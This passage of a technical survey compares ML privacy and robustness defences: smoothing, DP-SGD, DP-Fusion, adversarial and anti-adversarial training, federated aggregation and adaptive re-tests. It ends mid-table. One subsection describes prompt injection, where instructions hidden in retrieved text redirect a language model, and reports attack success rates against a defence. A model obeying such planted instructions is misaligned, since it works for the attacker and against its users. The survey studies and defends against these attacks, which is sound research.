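| DP-SGD, least noise | 97.3% | 44% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |
| Random replacement of some labels | 95.4% | 71% |

At $\sigma = 0.1$, inversion success fell to 4%. All the smoothing results use 100 noisy copies per query.

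The theorem doesn't explain these numbers. The classifier returned a label for every query without checking whether it could certify the label, and with 100 copies and $\sigma = 0.1$, no certificate could have exceeded a radius of about 0.17. More fundamentally, the theorem is about hiding which input someone submitted, but in model inversion the attacker submits the inputs and already knows them. The 4% measures how much smoothing disrupts one attack at its recommended settings. An attacker who expected smoothing might do better with larger changes to the image.

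The comparison with DP-SGD is also less informative than it looks, because DP-SGD limits what a model reveals about any one training photograph, while inversion recovers what a named person looks like. The model can learn that from many photographs of the person, so even a strong guarantee for each photograph wouldn't necessarily prevent inversion.

This version of DP-SGD had no meaningful guarantee, because its $\varepsilon$ was between 3.25 million and 115 million. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that enough noise for a useful $\varepsilon$ would have ruined the accuracy. They also describe the two methods as complementary. So the experiment shows that smoothing disrupted this attack with less loss of accuracy than lightly noised training, but not that smoothing protects training data better in general. An attacker who obtains the weights can skip the smoothing, whereas the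 protection from DP-SGD is in the weights.

Smoothing did not stop model extraction. When the researchers copied a smoothed image classifier by querying it, the copy became less accurate only as the smoothed classifier did. This is also a problem for the inversion result, because an attacker could copy the smoothed model and then run inversion on the copy, with full access to its confidence scores and gradients. The paper doesn't test that combination.

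### Clipping and noise against poisoning

At the usual privacy levels, DP-SGD certifies protection against only a few poisoned records, but clipping each example's gradient and adding noise might still make poisoning harder. Suppose a training step uses 500 photographs whose gradients have length 1, plus one poisoned photograph whose gradient has length 50. Without clipping, the poisoned photograph affects the model's weights as much as 50 ordinary ones. Clipping at length 1 reduces its effect to that of one ordinary photograph, and the noise can then mask part of that effect.

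The audits by Jagielski and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Clipping defeated their standard backdoor but not ClipBKD, the poison they designed for clipped training. Clipping therefore helps against attackers who rely on large gradients, but an attacker who knows about it can choose a different strategy. However, ClipBKD only had to be detectable, so the audits don't show how well clipping would stop a 50-image backdoor from working.

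The cause of the DP-SGD results in the inversion experiment is also uncertain. The success rate fell from 73% to 44% even with $\varepsilon$ at 115 million. Clipping and a little noise may have caused this, but using DP-SGD also required replacing one type of layer in the network, which could account for part of the difference.

### Limiting the influence of marked text

DP-Fusion applies privacy noise to language models and keeps a usable guarantee. Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-FUSION*, designed it to paraphrase documents without revealing the names, dates and other details that someone has marked as sensitive. It is a distant relative of PATE, the teacher-voting method. For every token of output, it does the following:

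1. Run the model on the document without the marked text, which gives a probability distribution $Q$ for the next token.
2. Run it again with the marked text, which gives a second distribution $P$.
3. Mix them as $\lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$, using the largest $\lambda$ for which the Rényi divergence between the mixture and $Q$ stays below a limit $B$.
4. Draw the next token from the mixture.

One experiment tested the privacy of paraphrased court documents by having an attacker pick the hidden details from five candidates, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The best attack succeeded 63% of the time when the model paraphrased the full document, 28% when the sensitive details were deleted first, and 26% to 29% with DP-Fusion. DP-Fusion was barely better than deletion on these documents, but it retained noticeably more content on medical records, where more than half of the text was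 sensitive. Its privacy guarantee covers only text marked as sensitive, and an off-the-shelf tool for finding personal details missed 3.9% of them.

The same limit can also apply to malicious text, not only secret text. Many systems let a language model read web pages or retrieved documents, where an attacker can hide instructions. This attack is called *prompt injection*. If the defender marks the untrusted text, DP-Fusion limits how far that text can shift the output.

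A short calculation shows how this works. The Rényi divergence of order 2, which DP-Fusion uses, implies that a token with probability $Q(y)$ in the absence of the marked text can have a probability of at most

$$\sqrt{e^{B}\,Q(y)}$$

in the mixture. Suppose the attacker wants the answer to start with a word that would otherwise have a probability of one in a million. The table compares this bound with the results of an experiment in which Thareja and colleagues planted ten different instructions in retrieved text, for 1,000 test cases in total. An attack succeeded if the model repeated the attacker's phrase exactly.

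| Limit $B$ | Bound for a one-in-a-million word | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16% | 0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 15% | 12.8% |
| 100 | none | 51.9% |
| No defence | none | 51.2% |

The close match at $B = 10$ is a coincidence, since one in a million is only an illustration, but the bound explains why protection disappears between 5 and 100. The paper's main text gives a success rate of at least 90% without the defence, but only the most effective of the ten instructions reached that level.

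The guarantee for a whole answer is weaker because the privacy losses from each token add up. With one marked passage and $\delta = 0.001$, the paper's formula gives $\varepsilon = 2BT + 6.9$ for an answer of $T$ tokens. For 100 tokens and $B = 0.01$, $\varepsilon$ is 8.9, which still limits the probability of a phrase that was originally one in a million to about 0.8%. With $B = 1$, $\varepsilon$ is 207 and the bound is useless, so the 0% at that setting is only an experimental result.

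The experiment was also easy for the defender, who knew which passage was poisoned and could simply have deleted it. A real system would have to mark every source it doesn't trust and run the model once more for each. The experiment didn't measure whether the answers would still be useful in that case. But where the guarantee applies, it covers any instruction an attacker might write in the marked text, not just the ten the researchers tried.

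### Which guarantees carried over

| Technique | What is proved in the new use | What rests on experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial regularization | Privacy only if training finds the strongest attacker | Resistance to actual attacks |
| MemGuard | Labels stay the same and distortion is limited | Misleading the attacker |
| Image cloaking | Nothing | Misidentification by recognizers |
| Robust Privacy | One certified label barely distinguishes nearby inputs | Resistance to model inversion |
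| Clipping with little noise | No useful limit on poisoning | Resistance to large-gradient attacks |
| DP-Fusion | Marked text has limited influence on each token | Zero attack success at $B = 1$ |

The two techniques with a useful security proof, Robust Privacy and DP-Fusion, limit how much an output can change when a specified part of the input changes, whatever the attacker does with either. Adversarial regularization, MemGuard and cloaking were optimized against particular networks, and each failed against a different network or a simple threshold. A valid proof can still be paired with an experiment it doesn't cover, as in the inversion test of Robust Privacy.

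## Experiments on how protecting one property affects the other

Researchers mostly test a defence against the attack it was built for, but some systems need protection against several. A face classifier that unlocks an office door, for example, has to resist eyeglasses designed to fool it and also keep its training photographs private. Experiments since 2019 show that each protection can weaken the other, though the size of the effect depends on the training settings and on which privacy attack the researchers used.

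### What adversarial training reveals about its training set

In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal ran membership inference attacks against networks trained with six defences. Three were forms of adversarial training: the standard version by Mądry and colleagues, a distributional version that penalizes large changes to an image instead of forbidding them, and a difference-based version that penalizes any difference between the network's outputs for an image and its altered copy. The other three were certified defences, which minimize a provable upper bound on the worst loss an attacker could cause.

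The first attack uses the simple confidence threshold. A new version turns the image into an adversarial example before checking the confidence. Against certified defences, the attacker can also use the proved worst-case confidence. The table gives the accuracy of the best of these attacks, where guessing would achieve 50%.

| Training method | Yale faces | Clothing images | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
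| Ordinary | 55.9% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| Standard adversarial training | 68.8% | 64.5% | 75.7% |
| Distributional | 64.1% | 59.5% | 67.2% |
| Difference-based | 65.6% | 58.8% | 67.1% |
| Certified, duality | 64.5% | 50.6% | not tested |
| Certified, abstract interpretation | 67.1% | 50.8% | not tested |
| Certified, interval bounds | 76.1% | 52.7% | not tested |

The leakage comes from robustness that doesn't carry over to new images. After standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the network withstood attacks on 96% of its training images but only 47% of test images. An attacker could therefore alter an image and guess "member" if the network still classifies it correctly. By the formula for the crude attack on adversarial regularization, this guess would be right 74.7% of the time, which accounts for almost all the measured leakage. With unaltered images, the guess would be right only 56.4%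 of the time, because the network classified 100% of training images and 87% of test images correctly.

Song, Shokri and Mittal attribute this to the influence of single records. Adversarial training makes the network give the same prediction throughout a small region around each training image, so each image affects more of the network's behaviour. To test this explanation, they removed ten training images at a time, 60 in total, then retrained the network and measured how much its confidence in the removed images changed. The change was larger for the adversarially trained network than for the ordinary one.

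Leakage also rose with the strength of the defence. Membership inference was 66.5% accurate when the training attack could change each pixel by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255, 72.4% at 4 levels, and 75.7% at 8 levels.

The certified defences seem to be an exception on clothing images, but those networks classified only 75% to 90% of their own training images correctly, so they had little information about those images to leak. When the researchers trained one certified defence on a fifth of CIFAR-10, a set small enough for the network to fit, the attack's accuracy rose from 71.5% without the defence to as much as 78.5% with it.

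Better generalization may reduce the conflict between robustness and privacy. An extra penalty that made the network treat ordinary and altered images more alike raised robust accuracy on new Yale faces from 77.6% to 88.5%. It also lowered the accuracy of membership inference attacks from 68.8% to 63.1%, still well above the 55.9% for ordinary training. Song, Shokri and Mittal leave open whether the conflict is fundamental. Hayes showed in a theoretical analysis that adversarial training can raise or lower membership leakage, depending on the size of the allowed changes and of the training set (summarized in Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020, *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*).

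The attack accuracies are averages over members and non-members, with the best threshold chosen for each network. They show that adversarial training leaks more, but they don't measure how many members an attacker could identify with very few false positives.

### How DP-SGD affects adversarial robustness

Privacy training can also make a network easier to fool. Tursynbek and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with and without DP-SGD. The private training used a noise level of 1.3 and a clipping length of 1, which gave an $\varepsilon$ below 5. On unaltered digits, the private network was 96.5% accurate and the ordinary one 99.1%. When an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 60.9% for the private network and 80.4% for the ordinary one, and larger changes defeated both.

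The private network also did worse without an attacker. Its accuracy on brightened digits was 28%, compared with 97% for the ordinary network. Its decision boundaries were more sharply curved and about 16% closer to the test images.

With large clipping lengths, however, the private network appeared to resist strong attacks better than the ordinary one. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, traced this to gradient masking. In a network like the one Tursynbek and colleagues used, many gradients were zero and others were extremely large, so attacks that follow gradients got stuck. This did not hinder a boundary attack, which needs only the predicted labels.

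The next table gives results for that network. The middle column shows how often the boundary attack succeeded with a change of Euclidean size 1 or less. The last column shows the size of the change that a separate optimization attack needed to fool the network every time.

| Noise level $\sigma$, clipping length $C$ | Boundary attack success | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.1% | 1.20 |
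| $\sigma=0$, $C=10$ | 17.0% | 1.38 |
| $\sigma=1.3$, $C=1$ | 21.6% | 1.37 |
| $\sigma=1.3$, $C=3$ | 26.6% | 1.17 |
| $\sigma=1.3$, $C=5$ | 51.3% | 0.80 |
| $\sigma=1.3$, $C=10$ | 86.9% | 0.45 |
| $\sigma=2$, $C=10$ | 98.3% | 0.29 |

The four rows with $\sigma = 1.3$ have the same privacy guarantee. DP-SGD adds noise in proportion to the clipping length $C$, so $C$ cancels out of the calculation of $\varepsilon$. But at a fixed learning rate, raising $C$ from 1 to 10 makes the noise added to the weights at each step ten times larger. Most of the damage in this table therefore comes from a poor choice of settings, and a company could avoid it without giving up any privacy.

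Private training with $\sigma = 1.3$ and $C = 1$ may still make a network somewhat easier to attack. On a second network, the boundary attack succeeded 38.5% of the time with these settings, compared with 27.5% after ordinary training. Both papers' attack results come from handwritten digits, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a modern face classifier.

*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation for the effect. The noise in DP-SGD makes the weights grow during training. If an attacker adds a pattern $\zeta$ to an image, the input to a neuron with weights $w$ changes by $\langle w, \zeta\rangle$, so larger weights amplify the attack. The noise also leads the network to learn patterns unrelated to the correct label. The theorem covers only two-layer networks, but the explanation based on weight growth fits the experiments well,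 because larger clipping lengths add more noise to the weights.

Pretraining on public data may also help. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) cites work by Zhang and Bu and by He and colleagues in which public pretraining, careful privacy settings and fine-tuning improved the trade-off.

### Training for both at once

Adversarial training and data augmentation create extra copies of each training image, and every copy could leak information about the original. Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023), in *Augment then Smooth*, deal with this in a method called DP-CERT:

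1. Make several noisy or adversarial copies of each training image.
2. Average the gradients of the original and its copies.
3. Clip that average, add the usual DP-SGD noise, and update the weights.
4. After training, use randomized smoothing to certify predictions.

Clipping comes after averaging, so one person's image and all its copies together can contribute at most $C$, and the copies don't weaken the privacy guarantee. Smoothing doesn't weaken it either, because it is post-processing.

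With $\varepsilon = 3$ and smoothing noise of 0.25, these shares of test images were classified correctly and certified at a radius of 0.25:

| Training method | Handwritten digits | Clothing images | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.6% | 55.5% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD | 88.3% | 53.2% | 3.3% |
| DP-CERT with Gaussian noise | 95.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |

DP-CERT lowered ordinary accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, where all the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy was 87.6% with DP-CERT and 89.7% with plain DP-SGD. Copies with random noise worked about as well as adversarial ones, which take much longer to produce. On handwritten digits, plain DP-SGD even led to more certified images than ordinary training, so private training doesn't always reduce certified robustness.

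The comparison doesn't show that privacy can be added without a loss, because the ordinary network never trained on noisy copies, and smoothing works poorly on a network trained without them, whether or not it is private. A fairer baseline would be a non-private network trained on the same copies.

The privacy guarantee also holds when the copies are adversarial, but at $\varepsilon = 3$ it allows a membership attack to be correct up to 95% of the time on equal numbers of members and non-members. Song, Shokri and Mittal measured an attack accuracy of 75.7%, and ruling that out would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.1 or less. Actual leakage may be far below the guaranteed limit, as it was in most audits.

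### Why fragile features hinder model inversion

Defending against model inversion also conflicts with robustness. Recent attacks reconstruct faces using the classifier's weights and public photographs, which help make the faces realistic. Researchers count an attack as successful if a separate recognition network identifies the reconstructed face as the right person.

Several defences assume that a network leaks because its internal representations depend too strongly on the training images. MID and BiDO penalize this dependence directly, while TL-DMI trains fewer of the network's weights on the private images. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) tested this assumption in three ways in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*.

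HSIC measures dependence between two sets of data, including nonlinear dependence. For an undefended face classifier, HSIC was about 72 at each of four layers, and an inversion attack succeeded 88% of the time. The defense TL-DMI reduced the success rate to 19% but left HSIC almost unchanged. Strengthening BiDO's penalty lowered HSIC below 10 at three of the layers, but inversion still succeeded 81.5% of the time, slightly more often than against ordinary BiDO.

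In another experiment, the researchers shuffled the names on the training photographs. The network memorized 99.6% of the shuffled labels, yet inversion produced faces that looked nothing like the people in the photographs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each shuffled name was attached to photographs of many different people, so there was no single face to recover.

They also deleted about 98% of the pixels in every training image before training. Inversion still succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 63% for an undefended network whose training they stopped early to give it similar accuracy. An attacker can use general knowledge of faces to fill in much of the missing detail. This is a serious problem for defences that rely on discarding pixels to protect privacy, although the attack recovers a person's appearance and not necessarily the deleted pixels.

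Torp and colleagues instead propose that the defences work because they make networks rely on non-robust features, the invisible patterns that adversarial examples exploit. A search for the face a network associates with a name would then find patterns that mean nothing to a person. If this is right, networks that leak less should also be easier to fool.

One study of 18 networks, some undefended and others protected with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI, used each network's ordinary accuracy and its accuracy under three sizes of adversarial change to predict its leakage. The best model accounted for about 95% of the variation in leakage ($R^2 = 0.95$). Ordinary accuracy added almost nothing once the model included the accuracies under adversarial change. Fitting five coefficients to 18 networks makes a close fit easier, but the relationship held in 56 versions of the analysis and for a second inversion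 attack.

The relationship doesn't hold for every pair of networks. On one dataset, the network defended with MID leaked less than the undefended one and also withstood the largest of the three changes more often. The relationship also fails for defences such as NegLS and Trap-MID, which disrupt the gradients that an inversion attack follows.

At the usual limit of 8 brightness levels, every network, including the undefended ones, had a robust accuracy of zero. This test therefore used limits of about 0.6 of a level or less, and an ordinary image file can't store changes that small. At a limit of about 0.13 of a level, the undefended face classifier had a robust accuracy of 90%, and the one with TL-DMI had zero. That supports the explanation, but a company whose classifier already fails against ordinary attacks would lose little practical security by adopting such a defence.

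### Anti-adversarial training

To find out whether non-robust features cause the protection, Torp and colleagues trained networks to rely on them. Their *anti-adversarial training* minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda \min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y')\Big], \qquad y'\neq y$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. For the second, suppose the algorithm picks a photograph of Alice and a random wrong name, Bob. It searches for a small change $\delta$ that makes the current network predict "Bob", then trains the network to make that prediction. The altered photograph still looks like Alice, so only the invisible pattern points to "Bob", and the network learns to rely on such patterns. Standard adversarial training would instead train it to predict "Alice" for the same picture. The coefficient $\lambda$ weights the second term.

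The researchers trained ten networks, randomly assigning half to ordinary training and half to the new method. Inversion attacks succeeded 84% of the time against the ordinary networks and 6.5% of the time against those trained with the new method. In wider tests, the method protected better than seven existing defences and was also more accurate.

Because assignment was random, the extra term clearly caused the drop. The case that non-robust features explain the drop is strong but less direct, because the term could also make the attack's search harder in other ways. An attacker with the weights might also train a more robust copy on the network's outputs and invert the copy.

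These results don't carry over to membership inference. Inversion recovers what Alice looks like, while membership inference depends on how differently the network responds to one particular photograph of her from the others. For example, inversion failed against the network with shuffled names, but someone who knew a photograph and its shuffled label could infer membership almost perfectly, because the network gives that label for nearly every member and almost never for a new photograph.

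Anti-adversarial training still fits the correct label of every training photograph, so it may leave membership leakage unchanged. The study did not measure this, because all four of its privacy measures concern reconstruction. Robustness defences do not always help inversion attacks. In the experiments on Robust Privacy, smoothing disrupted an inversion attack that used only predicted labels.

### Conflicts when the data stays with its owners

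In federated learning, each participant trains on its own data and sends only a model update to a central server. A server that can see the updates can defend against poisoning, for example by discarding any update that is very different from the rest. But an update can reveal private data. *Secure aggregation* hides the updates by having every pair of participants agree on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. The random numbers cancel in the sum, so the server can compute the total but can't see any single update.

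Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that the filter needs to detect outliers. Suppose nine participants each send an update of 1 and an attacker sends 50. A server that has access to all ten numbers can drop the 50 and compute an average of 1. With secure aggregation, the server receives only the total of 59, so it computes an average of 5.9 and can't identify who skewed it.

Participants can use cryptography to prove that their updates are below a size limit without revealing the updates. Like clipping in DP-SGD, this blocks oversized updates but not small ones that point in a harmful direction. The server could also add up the updates in small groups and discard suspicious groups, but this exposes more about each participant and throws away honest updates along with the poisoned one.

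*Local differential privacy* has a similar problem. Here people add the noise themselves before they send anything, so they don't have to trust the server. In the simplest protocol, each person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability $p = e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ and gives the opposite answer otherwise. If $\bar r$ is the share of "yes" reports, the server estimates the true share as

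$$\hat q = \frac{\bar r - (1-p)}{2p-1}$$

The division undoes the effect of the noise, but it also magnifies false reports. An attacker who skips the random step and always sends "yes" counts as $p/(2p-1)$ people with a true "yes". That is about 1.6 people at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 10.5 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

With a million respondents and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the noise causes a typical error of about one percentage point. If 1% of respondents replace a true "no" with a fixed "yes", they raise the estimate by about 10.5 points. If a trusted server collected the true answers and added the noise itself, the same people could raise the estimate by only one point. The server can't remove their reports, because the protocol is designed to make every individual answer plausible.

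### Predicting which protections conflict

Testing every combination of defences and attacks would take many experiments, so researchers have looked for general rules. In *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (2024), Duddu, Szyller and Asokan conjecture that most side effects of defences come from overfitting and memorization. A network overfits when it does better on its training data than on new data. It memorizes a record if removing that record from training would make the network much less likely to predict the record's label.

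Their framework lists factors that affect both, such as the size of the training set, the number of weights, the smoothness of the loss and the distance from records to the decision boundary. One can predict a defence's side effect by identifying which factors it changes and how those factors affect the other risk.

The privacy leakage caused by adversarial training fits the framework very well. Leakage increased with the gap between robustness on training and test images, and the retraining experiment measured something close to the framework's definition of memorization. Networks that underfitted leaked little. However, the fit depends on which factor is considered. The framework associates memorized records with a short distance to the decision boundary, but adversarial training increases leakage even though it pushes the boundary away from training images.

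The framework explains the loss of robustness under DP-SGD less well. Private training reduces memorization, yet the networks became easier to fool, and the size of the effect varied greatly between settings with the same $\varepsilon$. Memorization therefore doesn't seem to be the cause. Curved decision boundaries are a more natural explanation, and the framework does include a related factor, the smoothness of the loss.

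The inversion results go against the conjecture more directly, because a network that had memorized its shuffled labels resisted reconstruction. The framework also associates reliance on stable features with less memorization, while Torp and colleagues got more protection from unstable ones. The two papers mean slightly different things by "unstable", so this isn't a strict contradiction. In federated learning and local differential privacy, the conflicts come from what the server can see, not from overfitting.

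Duddu, Zhang and Asokan address a narrower question, whether two existing defences still work when a company uses both without modifying them. Their rule, *Def\Con*, depends on whether each defence acts before, during or after training:

1. If both act at the same stage, they conflict when the later one changes the whole model or dataset, because it can override the earlier one. Otherwise they are compatible.
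2. If they act at different stages, they conflict when the earlier one relies on a weakness that the later one removes. Otherwise they are compatible.

For example, a company can prove that it owns a model by planting a backdoor in the training data as a watermark. Adversarial training weakens backdoors, so the two methods conflict under the rule, which matches earlier experiments.

According to Aalto University's *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026), Def\Con was right for 27 of 30 new combinations. The original paper reports a balanced accuracy of 86%, a measure that gives conflicting and compatible pairs equal weight. A simpler rule that only checks whether the defences act at different stages reached 36%. Those tests used two image datasets, and Def\Con ignores any loss in the model's ordinary accuracy.

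Def\Con reports a conflict between adversarial training and DP-SGD, since both change the whole network during training. This agrees with earlier work in which combining the two made networks generalize worse. Def\Con also reports a conflict between adversarial and anti-adversarial training, which is obviously right. But its rule only covers whether one defence undoes another, so a company that used adversarial training alone would get no warning about membership inference.

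Under the rule, smoothing should not conflict with DP-SGD if it counts as a step after training, because DP-SGD doesn't rely on any weakness that smoothing removes. But in experiments by Wu and colleagues, plain DP-SGD increased the share of certified images on handwritten digits and reduced it on CIFAR-10. Whether the two defences are compatible can therefore depend on the dataset, which a rule based only on the stage and type of defence doesn't take into account.

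## Re-tests of privacy defences by attackers who adapt to them

Adversarial regularization, MemGuard and image cloaking all did well in their designers' tests, then failed when other researchers attacked them. Many defences against adversarial examples had already failed in the same way, and robustness researchers responded by requiring that every defence be tested against an adaptive attack. Privacy researchers have since followed this rule when re-testing defences against membership inference and model inversion, as well as methods for deleting a record from a trained model.

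### How robustness researchers learned the rule

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to resist a white-box attacker, but none had a proof. Seven seemed strong only because their gradients were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, keeping their changes to the inputs within the size that each defence was supposed to resist.

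Some of the defences first sent the image through a clean-up step $g$ that has no usable gradient. But a clean-up step barely changes the image, so $g(x) \approx x$. The attacker can therefore run an image $\hat x$ forwards through the whole defence and, when computing the gradient, pretend that $g$ did nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

The approximation is rough, but over many small steps it still leads to an adversarial example.

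Only adversarial training and a variant of it didn't depend on gradients being useless to an attacker. The standard version still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, but this is an upper limit on the network's robustness, because a better attack could lower it. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender would have to show that no attack can succeed, since one successful attack is enough to show that a defence can be bypassed.

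By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke all thirteen recent defences they examined. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than the designers' own and used only well-known tools. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, so the researchers concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

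They chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't an estimate of how often defences fail in general. They don't claim that the underlying ideas are worthless, but their re-tests show that the published claims were too strong.

### The attacker moves last

Song and Mittal applied the rule to membership inference in 2020. In their version, the attacker always knows the defence fully and chooses an attack after the defence is fixed. Four of the six attacks in MemGuard's original evaluation had not taken the defence into account.

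A weak baseline can also make an attack look better than it is. Nasr and colleagues reported that an attacker with a network's weights could infer membership on CIFAR-100 with 74.3% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for an attacker who saw only its outputs. Song and Mittal reached 73.7% from the outputs alone using their simple confidence thresholds, so most of the apparent benefit of having the weights came from the weakness of the earlier output-only attack.

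They also estimated each record's probability of being a member and found large differences between records, which an average over all records does not show.

### Average leakage and the most exposed record

Aerni and colleagues use an absurd defence, which they call "name and shame", to illustrate the problem. It ignores all its training data except one person's record, and outputs 1 if that record is present and 0 if it isn't. This gives that person no privacy and everyone else perfect privacy. In a standard test on 50,000 records, an attack's true positive rate could exceed its false positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points, so the defence would pass easily. It would look even better with more records.

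Ordinary training has a milder version of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues took 20,000 undefended networks, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They ran LiRA with 64 of them as shadow models and the rest as targets, and measured the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% in two ways:

- **Across the population:** The attacker guesses about all 50,000 images for one network, and may wrongly accuse 25 of the 25,000 non-members. On average, this attacker identified 4% of the members.
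- **For one image:** The attacker guesses about the same image for every network, and may be wrong for about 10 of the 10,000 networks that never trained on it. For the most exposed image, the attacker recognized 99.9% of the networks that had trained on it.

The population figure is low because most images resemble many others in the training set, so a network classifies them similarly whether or not it trained on them. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a picture of people labelled "truck" or a boat on land. A network is unlikely to classify a picture of people as a truck unless it has memorized that picture. Such images are rare enough that even the 500 most exposed had a combined rate of only 63%.

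Picking the highest of 50,000 rates exaggerates the result a little, but each rate comes from thousands of networks, so luck can't explain much of the gap between 4% and 99.9%. The gap also matters for differential privacy, which is meant to protect every record. By the formula from the audits, ignoring $\delta$, an $\varepsilon$ of 3.7 would allow the 4% rate, while the 99.9% rate requires at least 6.9.

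A company needs the population figure to know how many of its customers an attacker could identify, but that figure can be badly misleading about the risk to a customer with an unusual record.

### Five defences on CIFAR-10

Training 20,000 networks for every defence would take far too much compute, so Aerni and colleagues used 500 canaries that imitate the most exposed records. For each defence, they trained 64 networks, each on a random half of the canaries and the same 49,500 ordinary images. Each network was the target once, with the other 63 serving as shadow models. This gave 32,000 guesses, about half of them about non-members, so a false positive rate of 0.1% means about 16 non-members wrongly labelled as members.

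Where a defence had privacy settings, the researchers tuned them for the best privacy that kept accuracy at 88% or higher. They then looked for each defence's weak point.

*HAMP* replaces a network's confidence scores with random ones in the same order. This is confidence masking, so the researchers used a label-only attack that checks which of 18 shifted or mirrored copies of an image the network classifies correctly.

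*Self-supervised learning* (SSL) trains most of the network without labels, by teaching it to represent altered copies of the same image similarly. Mislabelled canaries don't work here because this stage uses no labels. The researchers planted ImageNet pictures as canaries instead, and measured how similarly the network represented two altered copies of each one. This attack needs access to the network's internal representations. The researchers tested two versions of SSL, SimCLR and MoCo.

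*SELENA* resembles PATE. It trains 25 teacher models on overlapping parts of the data, and a student learns each image's label only from teachers that didn't train on that image. SELENA's designers proved that a teacher's output for an image then reveals nothing about whether that image was in the training set. But the proof doesn't cover what the output reveals about other images. If the training set contains a mislabelled image and a near-copy of it, teachers that trained on the mislabelled image can pass on the wrong label when labelling the near-copy. The researchers therefore planted mislabelled images along with duplicates.

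*RelaxLoss* stops the training loss from falling below a set level, and *data-free distillation* trains the final network only on synthetic images. Standard LiRA with mislabelled canaries was enough to attack both defences.

The table gives true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%:

| Training method | Accuracy | Standard LiRA, random images | Adapted test, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
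| None of the defences | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| SSL (SimCLR) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| SSL (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

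Data-free distillation looked the most private of the five defences in the standard test but was nearly the least private in the adapted test. The final network is never trained directly on the private photographs, yet it still learned some of their wrong labels.

Only HAMP and SSL faced a new attack. For the other three, the increase came entirely from choosing more exposed records. SELENA's rate was 52.7% when each duplicate was in only half of the networks, and rose to 99.7% when the duplicates were always present.

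DP-SGD did much better than the other methods up to an accuracy of about 91%, but its formal guarantee doesn't explain this. The medium-accuracy version had an $\varepsilon$ above 3,000, and the high-accuracy version above 100 million. At these values, DP-SGD is an empirical defence like the others, and the low attack success rates show only that LiRA with three types of canary didn't break it. Aerni and colleagues knew of no attack adapted to DP-SGD that did better when the attacker sees only the final network.

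Even so, the comparison is useful for anyone proposing a new defence. Earlier papers had compared their defences with private networks that were less than 80% accurate, which made DP-SGD look impractical. Aerni and colleagues used newer training techniques and much less noise. But DP-SGD also failed at 91.8% accuracy, where SELENA was more accurate and leaked less in the main test. All these results come from one dataset of small images.

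### Re-testing defences against model inversion

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, re-tested defences against model inversion with attacks adapted to them. Researchers usually test these defences with the Plug-and-Play Attack, which searches the faces an image generator can produce for one that the classifier labels with the target's name. They tend to keep its published settings even when a defence was designed to disrupt the gradients that the attack follows.

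Smith and colleagues made two changes. They made the attack's steps ten times larger and replaced its loss function, using either ordinary cross-entropy or a version with *negative label smoothing*. Both have the form

$$-\sum_j q_j \ln p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the classifier's confidence in name $j$ and $q_j$ is the value the attacker aims for. The gradient with respect to the target's raw score, before the classifier turns scores into confidences, is $p_c - q_c$. With ordinary cross-entropy, $q_c = 1$, so the gradient vanishes as the confidence approaches 1 and the search stalls. Negative label smoothing sets $q_c$ to about 1.05. The gradient then never gets smaller than about 0.05, and the search continues.

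They tested 13 training methods: eight defences, anti-adversarial training, MixUp (training on blends of two images), adversarial training at two strengths, and ordinary training. The table shows how often a separate recognition network identified the right person on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs. The last column gives the score that a second, adversarially trained recognition network gave to the images from the standard attack.

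| Training method | Standard attack | Strongest of three attacks | Standard attack, robust evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 96.9% | 46.3% |
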